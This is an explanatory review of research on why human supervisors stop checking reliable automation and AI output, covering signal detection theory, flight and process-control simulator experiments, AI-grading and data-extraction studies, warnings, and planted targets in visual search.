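# Can surprise errors and metacognitive prompts restore vigilance in people supervising reliable automation?

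## Why people stop checking automation that rarely fails

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant, because it usually works. The term was in use in aviation by the 1970s. It now applies to anyone whose job is to approve a machine's work, including pilots, plant operators, baggage screeners, and people who review text, code or decisions from artificial intelligence (AI). Organisations employ these supervisors to catch rare failures, but a long run of correct results gives them less and less reason to look, so they often miss a failure when it comes.

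Researchers have tried two remedies. The first is to show supervisors errors on purpose, either in training or by planting known errors in the live work. Unlike natural errors, which the automation makes by itself, planted errors are known to someone beforehand, who can check whether the supervisor caught them. The second is the metacognitive prompt, a request that supervisors examine their own judgement, for example by explaining it, rating their confidence in it, or deciding before they see the machine's answer. Much of the evidence on both remedies comes from process-control simulators, laboratory visual search and airport screening, and less comes from supervising AI, so the setting of each result matters a good deal.

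### Four names for a missed error

Suppose a hospital employs a reviewer to check AI-written summaries of patient records against the records. Two in a hundred summaries contain an error, so the prevalence of errors is 2%. The detection rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct summaries that the reviewer flags. The literature uses four terms for what can go wrong here, and writers often conflate them.

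Complacency concerns how much the reviewer checks. In the first week the reviewer opens the record behind every summary, and after a month of nearly clean work opens one in five. According to Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), the American aviation incident-reporting system defines complacency in terms of an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The word "unjustified" matters because checking one summary in five may be sensible if errors are trivial, so a missed error does not by itself show complacency. Judging complacency requires a benchmark for how much checking the situation called for. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides one for a flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention between tasks. In that model, the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the automation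 was, and people who worked with constant, highly reliable automation had moved away from it to a strategy with a higher penalty.

Automation bias concerns how the reviewer uses the machine's output. If the summary gives the wrong dose and the reviewer signs it off with the record open on the desk, the reviewer has made a commission error by following wrong advice. If the AI marks doubtful summaries with a warning and the reviewer passes a bad one because it had no warning, the reviewer has made an omission error. Pilots make both kinds of error. In an experiment by Riley that Gawron reviews, a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing.

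The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection as time on task increases. For example, a reviewer might catch most errors at nine o'clock but fewer by eleven, even though errors are no rarer then. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) traces the finding to the Mackworth Clock Task, in which people watched a clock hand for rare irregular movements and detected fewer of them as the session went on.

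The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. If a hospital installs a better model and errors fall from one summary in ten to one in a hundred, reviewers miss a larger share of the remaining errors, even when they aren't tired. In the visual search experiment that made the effect widely known, misses rose from 7% to 30% when target prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

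Rarity and fatigue are easy to confuse because vigilance experiments also use rare signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes the two situations by how long the stimulus stays visible. In the classic vigilance experiments the signal appears only briefly, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. The hospital reviewer is in the radiologist's position, while someone watching an AI agent's actions scroll past in real time is closer to the participants in Mackworth's clock experiments. The distinction matters in practice because planting errors raises their prevalence without changing the length of the shift.

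A real case can involve several of these at once. Fortune (2026) reported that Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University professor who develops AI for healthcare, routinely used AI tools to polish his papers. One tool inserted a fabricated reference, and Topaz submitted the paper without noticing. He learned of the error some weeks later, when the journal asked about the source. He told the magazine, "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations." Nothing had flagged the reference, so missing it was an omission error, and his routine use of the tools before then looks much like complacency.

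### Constant reliability and the 1993 experiment

The laboratory evidence for complacency begins with *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Across two experiments, 40 people worked at a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were detecting the routine's failures substantially less often than those with changing reliability.

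*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report from the same laboratory a year earlier, describes what appears to be the main experiment in more detail. The experimenters tested 24 adults and programmed 16 malfunctions into every ten-minute block. At the high-reliability setting, the routine caught 14 of the 16 (87.5%) and left two for the person; at the low-reliability setting, it caught nine (56.25%) and left seven. When the routine missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in each of the next eleven. After the fourth block, the group with alternating reliability detected more than 80% of failures, while the group with constant reliability stayed at a low level. For the last 20 minutes,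 the experimenters shut the routine off to simulate a total breakdown. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did not reach the other group's level.

The alternating and constant groups faced the same average number of failures, 4.5 a block, so the number of failures does not explain why the alternating group monitored better. Half of the constant group always had two failures a block and the other half always had seven, while the alternating group moved between two and seven. Within the constant group, people who had seven failures to catch did not do significantly better than those who had two, which Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. With 24 people spread over four schedules, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, this evidence suggests that the automation's unchanging performance contributed more to complacency than the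 scarcity of failures did. The 1992 report borrows an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, "premature cognitive commitment", in which a person forms a view of a device on first encountering it and each similar encounter strengthens that view. If that is right, planting errors at a steady rate might not cure complacency, because the errors could become part of the routine.

The experimenters told everyone that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, so not knowing that it could fail cannot explain the misses. They also told everyone to focus on steering and fuel, which explains some of the neglect of the gauges. But both groups had the same instructions, so this cannot explain the difference between them. Although the constant-reliability group neglected the gauges, it did not steer or manage fuel measurably better than the other group.

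Parasuraman and colleagues found in the 1993 paper that when monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Complacency in this sense therefore depends on divided attention. Gawron describes similar evidence from Jones and Endsley, who analyzed incident reports from 1986 to 1992 and found that distraction by other tasks was the most frequent reason pilots had failed to monitor their systems. Someone whose only task is to review an AI's output may be less prone to complacency than these experiments suggest, and someone who approves it between meetings may be more prone.

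The simulated routine was also far worse than most automation people rely on. Even at its best, it missed one malfunction in eight. Molloy and Parasuraman tested the other extreme in 1996 in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, where the automation failed only once per session. Among people who were also doing other tasks, fewer caught the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. With only one failure per session, researchers can count how many people noticed it but can't measure an individual's detection rate. This is one reason most later experiments use failure rates too high to be acceptable in real use.

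### Missing more errors without seeing less well

A falling detection rate can mean that the reviewer has become worse at telling errors from correct work, or that the reviewer has become more reluctant to flag anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. It supposes that every summary gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong, such as an odd dosage or a date that does not fit. Summaries with errors give more of it on average, but some correct summaries look suspicious too, so the two sets overlap. In the simplest version each set forms a bell curve of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, written c, is the amount of evidence at which the reviewer starts to flag, measured from the midpoint between the centres; a higher c means fewer flags. When both curves have a standard deviation of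 1, the formulas that Lages (2024), in *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses*, sets out reduce to

detection rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With z for the inverse of Φ, one can also run the calculation backwards from observed rates: d′ is z(detection rate) minus z(false alarm rate), and c is minus half of their sum.

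A reviewer with sensitivity d′ = 2 and criterion c = 0 detects Φ(1), or 84%, of errors and has a false alarm rate of Φ(−1), or 16%. If the same reviewer starts requiring stronger evidence before flagging an error, and c rises to 1, the detection rate falls to Φ(0), or 50%, and the false alarm rate to Φ(−2), or about 2%. The reviewer now misses half the errors, even though their ability to tell errors from correct output has not changed.

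The shift looks like negligence, but it has a logic. In a thousand summaries with 20 errors among them, the reviewer at c = 0 catches 17 errors and wrongly flags about 156 correct summaries. At c = 1 the reviewer catches ten and wrongly flags 22. The total number of mistakes, misses and false alarms together, drops from 159 to 32. If p is the prevalence, the criterion that makes the total cost of mistakes as small as possible is

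c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

With p = 2% and both mistakes equally bad, the best criterion is 1.95, at which the reviewer catches only 17% of the errors. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion returns to 0. So a reviewer who minds misses and false alarms equally will drift towards flagging almost nothing as the AI improves. This drift is a failure because the hospital, and certainly the patient, would consider a miss much worse than a false alarm.

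Skinner and Giesbrecht distinguish the two explanations by false alarms, which rise when sensitivity declines and fall when the criterion becomes stricter. The detection rate falls in both cases. They add that this test fails if people raise almost no false alarms at the start, because the rate then has no room to fall. Many vigilance experiments have this flaw, as would records from any workplace where reviewers hardly ever send anything back.

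Signal detection theory also assumes that the reviewer has looked at each summary, but a complacent reviewer may approve some without reading them. Suppose a reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 reads 60% of summaries carefully and approves the rest unopened. The hit rate and false-alarm rate both fall by 40%. Calculating d′ and c from these lower rates would suggest that the reviewer had become less sensitive and stricter, even though neither sensitivity nor criterion had changed for the summaries they read.

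| What the reviewer does | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, neutral criterion | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Reads everything, strict criterion | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Reads everything, tells errors apart less well | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Leaves four in ten unread | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.65 |

Three different reviewers in this table each miss half the errors, and they need different help. When targets are rare in visual search, hits and false alarms usually both fall. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, takes this as a sign that people adopt a stricter criterion and give up the search sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention, after an experiment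 in which 60 people searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. The dispute matters for choosing a remedy, because adjusting the criterion will not much help a reviewer whose mind is wandering.

### Teachers who corrected a grade from an AI

The simulator studies are more than thirty years old, and their automation was a routine that monitored four gauges. A recent experiment tested whether experts correct a visible error when they believe an AI made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work that had been wrongly marked 5 out of 10. The mark was attributed to a colleague for half the teachers and to an AI grader for the other half. Independently of this, teachers were randomly assigned work that deserved either 8, which made the mark too harsh, or 2, which made it too lenient. A checklist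 next to the work showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teacher could easily infer the fair mark. The outcome was the distance between the fair mark and the mark the teacher then gave.

When the original mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had given the original, and 1.59 points if they believed an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.39-point average. When the original mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no statistically significant difference. Megalokonomou, quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, says people read an AI's strictness as competence.

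The AI label had a real but small effect, a fraction of a point on a ten-point scale. The baseline error may be more striking: teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague, and who had the answers marked for them, still finished well over a point from the fair grade. A good part of the deference in this experiment was to the mark already on the page, regardless of who had put it there, and the AI label added to that deference in only one direction.

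The competence explanation is less secure. Goulas and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect operates through an intermediate belief. They attribute about 73% of the effect for harsh marks to the grader's perceived ability and 47% to its perceived responsibility. They tested each belief separately, so the shares overlap. But they collected the ratings after the teachers had graded, and a teacher who has just let a mark stand has a motive to think well of whoever gave it. The result is also hard to reconcile with the raw ratings, in which teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI for both harsh and lenient marks.

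This experiment also posed a somewhat different problem from the flight simulation. Each teacher saw a single item and had no history with the grader, so nobody had time to grow complacent. The grading was labelled as AI but no AI produced it, although the researchers had compared its errors with those that ChatGPT-4o made on similar exercises. Since every mark was wrong, no teacher could raise a false alarm, so the data cannot separate sensitivity from criterion. The experiment does add evidence that professionals show automation bias, in the form of commission errors, toward work attributed to today's AI, even before experience with a reliable system could make the bias worse.

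### What a remedy could change

The experiments suggest three treatable causes, and each calls for a different remedy. The most obvious cause is that supervisors do not expect errors, and the simplest remedy to try is a warning. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warnings reduced a biased AI's influence on people's decisions in experiments with a medical setting. But the people in the flight simulation had also heard that the routine would fail, and the constant-reliability group still missed the failures. A warning seems to lose its effect over an hour in which people see hardly any errors, and planted errors are meant to change that experience.

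Checking also brings supervisors little reward. If 2% of records contain an error, the hospital reviewer opens an average of 50 records for each one that does, and nobody sees the care that went into the other 49. Other work competes for the same attention and usually has a more visible result. Planted errors can change this only if supervisors get some reward for catching them, so pay and recognition are part of the design.

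The remaining cause is unexamined confidence. Reviewers seldom learn of the errors they miss, so someone who has missed many can feel as if they have missed none. They therefore get little feedback to correct their confidence calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Expertise does not obviously protect against this. Topaz knew more about fabricated references than most authors do. In the Greek experiment, the extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were younger, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between some of these groups are uncertain. Metacognitive prompts address this cause directly by making reviewers state a judgement that would otherwise stay implicit. They do not make errors more frequent, and they add to the effort of each check.

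Some of the variation probably comes from differences between people that neither remedy can change. Gawron reports a study by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 undergraduates completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation before a similar simulation. Those who scored high on "complacency potential" were worse at both monitoring the automated system and steering by hand. Scores on this measure also correlated with proneness to boredom (0.60) and everyday lapses of attention (0.71). This pattern looks more like a general difficulty in staying with a dull task than misplaced trust in machines.

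According to Monash Business School, Megalokonomou thinks "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". The team is developing a training programme to show teachers how and when their judgement is likely to err.

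## Meeting failures in training or at the start of the work

Deliberately exposing supervisors to automation failures may change their behaviour more than telling them about failures. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, explain this effect with two feedback loops. In the first, each correct output raises trust, so people check the automation less. Because the automation is nearly always right, checking less has no bad consequences, and the habit strengthens. In the second, a failure lowers trust, so people check more. Reichenbach and colleagues expected a failure to have a much stronger effect than a correct output, so that one failure could outweigh many correct outputs.

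The effect can fail at several points. Suppose the hospital trains its reviewer with a summary that gives ten times the prescribed dose. If the reviewer misses the error and nobody points it out, the reviewer will count the summary as correct and trust the system more. A reviewer who does notice may become suspicious only of doses and still pass a summary that leaves out an allergy. Suspicion also helps only if the reviewer opens the records and takes in what they contain.

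Finally, the lesson has to last through the correct summaries that follow, although its effect can reasonably fade somewhat. A reviewer who simply keeps a tally would estimate the error rate at one in six after one error and five correct summaries, but at one in 21 after one error and 20 correct ones.

### False diagnoses and missed alarms

Much of the direct evidence comes from a Berlin laboratory's experiments with a simulator called AutoCAMS, in which participants look after a spacecraft's life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and proposes a repair. The tank levels, flow rates and graphs that would confirm or contradict its diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds. From the clicks, the experimenters can compare what each person looked at with what that person needed to see. Participants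 also have two side tasks, so their attention is divided, as it was in the flight simulation.

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested 24 people in this kind of simulation. Some experienced rare failures of the aid during training, while the others were only told that failures could occur. Those who had experienced failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. When the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). The participants who followed it had generally relied on earlier diagnoses without verifying them properly.

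Exposure to failures increased checking, and people who checked more made fewer commission errors. These results do not establish that the training prevented commission errors. Only five of the 24 participants (21%) made them, and with twelve people in each group, the difference would have reached statistical significance only if all five had been in the same group.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes a finding from the same three researchers' 2006 report on this kind of training. People who had encountered false diagnoses checked diagnoses more, but they did not check the system more when the aid gave no alert. They had learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses but still trusted it to alert them to failures.

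Bahner and colleagues therefore ran the reverse experiment, in which the failures in training were missed alarms. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow instructions. They told everyone that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. Training then included ten system faults. The aid detected all ten for one group and missed two for the other. To make sure people noticed the misses, the experimenters had them record every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit.

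The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when the aid was reporting nothing wrong, people who had experienced missed alarms requested about 19 readings a minute and the others about 14. At the tenth fault, 80% of the group that had only heard about failures made an omission error, compared with 18% of the group that had experienced them.

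By the thirteenth fault, the difference had disappeared, with error rates of 22% and 18%. The warned group appears to have learned from one missed alarm in the test what the others had learned in training. This suggests that exposure to failures in training has about the same effect as one real failure. Such training is much more valuable when the first real failure could be a disaster than when supervisors will soon meet a harmless one anyway.

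The training did not help participants catch the false diagnosis. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis, and 74% of participants followed the false one, with almost no difference between the groups. The aid had already missed two faults during the test, the second immediately before the false diagnosis, but most people did not extend their doubts about its alarms to its diagnoses.

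Bahner and colleagues consider this specificity desirable in itself, because people should trust each function according to its reliability, and the diagnoses had been correct until then. But to protect against failures of every function, training must include failures of each one. For the hospital, that would mean practising on summaries that omit something important as well as summaries that state something false. An AI that writes text has no clear list of functions, so it is harder to know when the training has covered enough.

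If training time is short, practice with wrong advice may deserve priority over practice with missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues gave people several trials with a perfect aid in another process-control simulation. The aid then either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of people's diagnoses much more than missing advice did.

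### First and second failures

The groups in the missed-alarm experiment were small, and training ended shortly before the test. Manzey and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students to see how long the effect of one failure lasts. The researchers told everyone that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always cross-check it. Half of the students received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final false one. The table shows how many people followed that final diagnosis.

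| | 5 correct diagnoses first | 20 correct diagnoses first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| A failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

An early failure cut commission errors by more than three quarters. The difference was statistically significant, but there were only 11 errors in all. With one more error in the early-failure group, it would not have been significant at the usual threshold.

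Manzey and colleagues compared how the early failure affected trust and checking in the two groups that worked with the aid for longer. Trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but it never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. Checking did not fade as the distrust did. Over the whole session, people who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. Participants apparently kept the habit of checking after their distrust had weakened. A survey of supervisors' trust could therefore mislead an employer who wants to know whether training still works.

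The number of correct diagnoses before the final failure made no significant difference, which surprised Manzey and colleagues. Among people with no earlier failure, those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made fewer errors than those who had seen five. This fits poorly with the idea that people grow steadily more careless the longer automation works without failing, and with the 1996 finding that people missed a single failure more often when it came late in a session. However, the tasks differ because an alarm alerts AutoCAMS participants when there is something to check, while people in the 1996 experiment had to notice the failure unprompted.

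Two hours is also too short to show whether one bad diagnosis still protects a plant operator months later. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months or years in real work. There are few other results to draw on. Sanchez, in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, observed that earlier research had almost completely ignored how errors are distributed over time.

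### Why people follow a false diagnosis

The difference in checking between 97% and 92% looks too small to explain a drop in commission errors from 20% to 5%. Part of the explanation may be that participants sometimes opened a reading without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what they had looked at and what it had shown. This let them sort the 11 commission errors into three kinds.

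Six people had not opened all the readings they needed. The previous experiments measured complacency as this kind of incomplete checking. One person had opened everything, correctly reported that the readings contradicted the aid, and followed it anyway without giving a clear reason. Manzey and colleagues call this discounting contradictory information. The remaining four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing", which means checking information without processing it. Of the 77 people who rejected the false diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

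Memory could produce the same pattern. The false diagnosis implied a standard nitrogen flow, so someone who had just accepted the diagnosis might misremember the reading to match. An earlier experiment in the same paper provides evidence that does not depend on memory. Of the 18 people who followed a false diagnosis in that experiment, 11 had opened every necessary reading. People who caught the error spent much longer than usual on readings that contradicted the diagnosis. Those who followed the diagnosis after opening some or all of the contradictory readings spent no longer than usual on them, which suggests that they had not noticed the conflict.

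These distinctions matter for training and for how an organisation monitors its supervisors. An access log could show that the hospital reviewer opened the record behind every summary, but not whether the reviewer compared the two. Forcing reviewers to open each record might fix incomplete checking but not the other two problems. Meeting a failure might do more if it gives people a reason to look for a conflict. However, the experiment had too few errors to show which kinds an early failure prevents.

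However, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their influential review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results do not contradict this if "prevented" means "eliminated". Two of the 44 people with an early failure still followed the final false diagnosis, and training with missed alarms left commission errors as common as before.

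### Three wrong suggestions from an AI

An obvious way to apply this to current AI is to have the system make mistakes in its first few outputs. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tried this with 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, modelling the errors on ones language models had made in the same kind of task. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for the others. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, four of them wrong, and the researchers measured performance on these.

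Workers who had begun with three wrong suggestions missed about as many of the later errors as those who had begun with three correct ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that people's beliefs about AI may be too firm for a few examples to change, or that people may judge each suggestion afresh. Among workers who had completed a survey a week earlier, those more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but also wrongly flagged correct suggestions more often.

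Early errors had little chance to matter in this design. More than half of the seven measured suggestions were wrong, so even workers who began with three correct ones soon saw many errors. Everyone had also worked through two examples before starting, one of them negative. Beck and colleagues describe no feedback after each table, so a worker who accepted the first three errors may have thought the AI was doing well. The Berlin experimenters, by contrast, made sure that people noticed the missed alarms in training. The result is good evidence that a few unannounced errors at the start do not improve checking when errors are common, but we can infer little from it about a system that is right 98% of the time.

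Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A reviewer who doesn't know the rules will miss those errors however alert they are, and needs training in the subject.

Beck and colleagues also varied the work involved in flagging an error. Some workers only had to mark a suggestion as incorrect, while others also had to enter the correct value. Those who had to enter a value flagged fewer suggestions, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics and the time they spent.

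This looks like a stricter criterion caused by the extra effort of flagging, and it would hurt the hospital even if overall accuracy stayed the same. Reviewers should be able to flag a suspicious output with one click and have someone correct it later. Otherwise, the effort of correction may offset some of the benefit of whatever made them suspicious.

### Experience compared with a warning

In the Berlin experiments, the comparison groups had all received a warning, so the experiments showed an advantage of meeting a failure over being warned. Vicente and Matute tested whether a warning is better than no warning. Their participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples as positive or negative according to which of two colours predominated. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of the same type. The participants then classified another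 25 samples without the AI.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 students heard that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some heard that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest heard nothing about its accuracy. On samples the AI got wrong, the "20% wrong" group misclassified 13%, the "80% right" group 20%, and the group that heard nothing 29%. The two accuracy statements mean the same thing, but only the one about errors gave a statistically significant benefit over hearing nothing, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted work.

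The second experiment tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Among 198 people, those who saw the warning misclassified about 17% of the samples the AI got wrong, while those who didn't see it misclassified about 30%. The third experiment repeated the warning with 243 people and added a group that worked without AI. The warned group misclassified 32% of those samples and the unwarned group 35%, which was not a significant difference, while the group without AI misclassified 4%. In this experiment, the warning helped only after the AI was switched off, when error rates were 15% for the warned group, 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for the group that never had the AI. The warning seems to have kept some people from adopting the AI's mistake as their own rule, but not from accepting it while the recommendation was on the screen.

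The same warning therefore worked in one experiment but not in a close replication. The task also suited warnings better than most supervision does, because it took about 15 minutes, had no competing side tasks, and gave people everything they needed to check the AI's answer. If a warning is unreliable under these conditions, there is little reason to expect one to protect a supervisor through a busy shift.

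Vicente and Matute did not test exposure to failures as a remedy. In the first experiment, they kept the AI's errors out of the first ten samples so that a bad first impression would not interfere. But every participant with the AI eventually met ten wrong recommendations, and this did not make them more careful. In the third experiment, both AI-assisted groups made more errors in the second half of the AI-assisted work than in the first. People can evidently follow an AI's wrong recommendations even when they know how often it is wrong. More than 80% of each group said afterwards that they had noticed the AI making mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%.

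This is hard to explain if the mechanism requires only that people meet failures. One explanation may be a lack of feedback. Vicente and Matute gave feedback in the practice trials, before the AI appeared, and describe none afterwards, so people who accepted a wrong recommendation had no way to learn that they had done so. Another possible explanation is that the AI always made the same mistake, which some people may have learned as the correct answer. No experiment here compares all four conditions on the same task: exposure with feedback, exposure without feedback, a warning, and no warning. Until one does, an organisation that shows its supervisors failures would be wise to tell them afterwards which outputs were wrong.

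### Whether early errors spoil trust in good advice

Exposure to failures could also make supervisors trust the automation too little. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who see an algorithm make mistakes become reluctant to use it, even when it outperforms humans. People similarly tend to underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, which *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* attributes to an expectation that machines will be perfect. A supervisor who has seen deliberate errors might then reject correct outputs, which wastes time and can introduce new mistakes. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that people with low trust in an AI will more often disregard its correct recommendations.

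The Berlin experiments confirm that trust falls, but they do not show whether people reject good advice as a result, because Manzey and colleagues measured trust, checking and commission errors, not how often participants turned down a correct diagnosis. People who had experienced an early failure checked more but did not take measurably longer, on average, to confirm or reject a diagnosis, although each person had only a handful of readings to open.

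Beck and colleagues measured under-reliance directly, as the share of correct suggestions that workers flagged as wrong. It rose slightly after three wrong suggestions at the start, but the researchers consider the increase minor and possibly spurious. This is weak reassurance, because the bad start did not help workers catch errors either and may have had too little effect to cause harm. There is somewhat better evidence that warnings do not cause under-reliance. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people who heard about the AI's errors did no worse than the others on samples where its advice was correct.

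What people do when they distrust an aid probably depends on whether they can check it. In AutoCAMS, a doubtful participant can open the readings to see whether the aid is right, and the hospital reviewer can do the same with the patient's record. Someone who receives a sales forecast has nothing to compare it with until the sales come in, so they can act on distrust only by ignoring the forecast. Deliberate errors should therefore carry less risk of under-reliance where checking is easy, which is also where extra checking is most useful.

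The choice of errors matters too. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed on an easy task than on a hard one. If trainers use absurd errors to make an impression, such as a summary that gives a patient's age as 400, reviewers may come to trust the system less than it deserves and get no practice at finding a plausible wrong dose.

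## How planted targets change the search for rare errors

After training ends, an organisation can keep planting errors for as long as the real work lasts. The most closely controlled evidence on the effects comes from visual search experiments, in which people look for a target among similar objects, such as a T among Ls or a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. Most of these people search without an automated aid. The targets stand in for errors, and the experimenters plant extra ones to see whether people then find more of the ordinary targets.

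### How rarity changes a search

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each was between a search with few targets (a prevalence of 1% to 30%) and one with many (40% to 60%). To average results from different tasks, they converted each to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. They subtracted the low-prevalence score from the medium-prevalence one, so a negative g for the criterion means people were stricter about reporting a target when targets were rare.

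On average, rarity made people much stricter, shifting their criterion by −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). It did not significantly change their sensitivity, which is their ability to recognise targets (average change 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

Individual tasks may differ from the average. Caruso and colleagues also calculated the range in which a new experiment's result should fall. This range was entirely negative for the criterion but ran from −0.66 to 0.92 for sensitivity, so in some tasks rarity may well make people worse at recognising targets.

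The estimate of −1.80 probably overstates the shift. Small studies tended to find bigger shifts than large ones, which can happen when small studies are published only if their results are striking. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the tasks are a likelier explanation. They also excluded more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because data were missing. These problems are unlikely to account for all of such a large effect, but its exact size is uncertain.

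The criterion shift was also 0.97 larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right than in studies without feedback. The interval around that estimate is wide (0.08 to 1.86), and the studies differed in other ways. Still, it raises a problem for schemes that plant errors, because they usually tell people about the errors afterwards.

### Planted Ts and Os

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, ran four experiments on planted targets with feedback. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among slightly misshapen Ls, with twelve letters on each screen. Every student completed a control block of 250 trials without feedback, 10% of which had a T, and another block with 250 trials of the same kind plus 50 extra ones. After each extra trial, students saw whether there had been a T, with a red circle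 around it if so. For about half of the students, the extra trials came together in the middle of the block, and half of those trials had a T. For the others, all 50 extra trials had a T and appeared at random points in the block.

On the ordinary trials, students found significantly more Ts in the block with extra trials. The effect was large by the usual standards, and scattering the extra trials worked about as well as grouping them. Students also took longer to decide that there was no T, averaging 2.99 seconds compared with 2.76. Becker and colleagues prefer scattered trials because these interrupt the real task only briefly and let an employer track performance over time.

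The second experiment tested whether the benefit extends to targets that nobody plants. The 160 students looked for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared on 15 of the 150 ordinary trials. The planted block added 50 trials with a target, and the experimenters varied how many had a T and how many had an O. The table gives the gain in detection on ordinary trials as Cohen's d, the average gain divided by its standard deviation. The middle column is calculated from the trial counts.

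| Share of planted targets that were of this kind | Share of all trials with this target (10% in the control block) | Gain in detection (d) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

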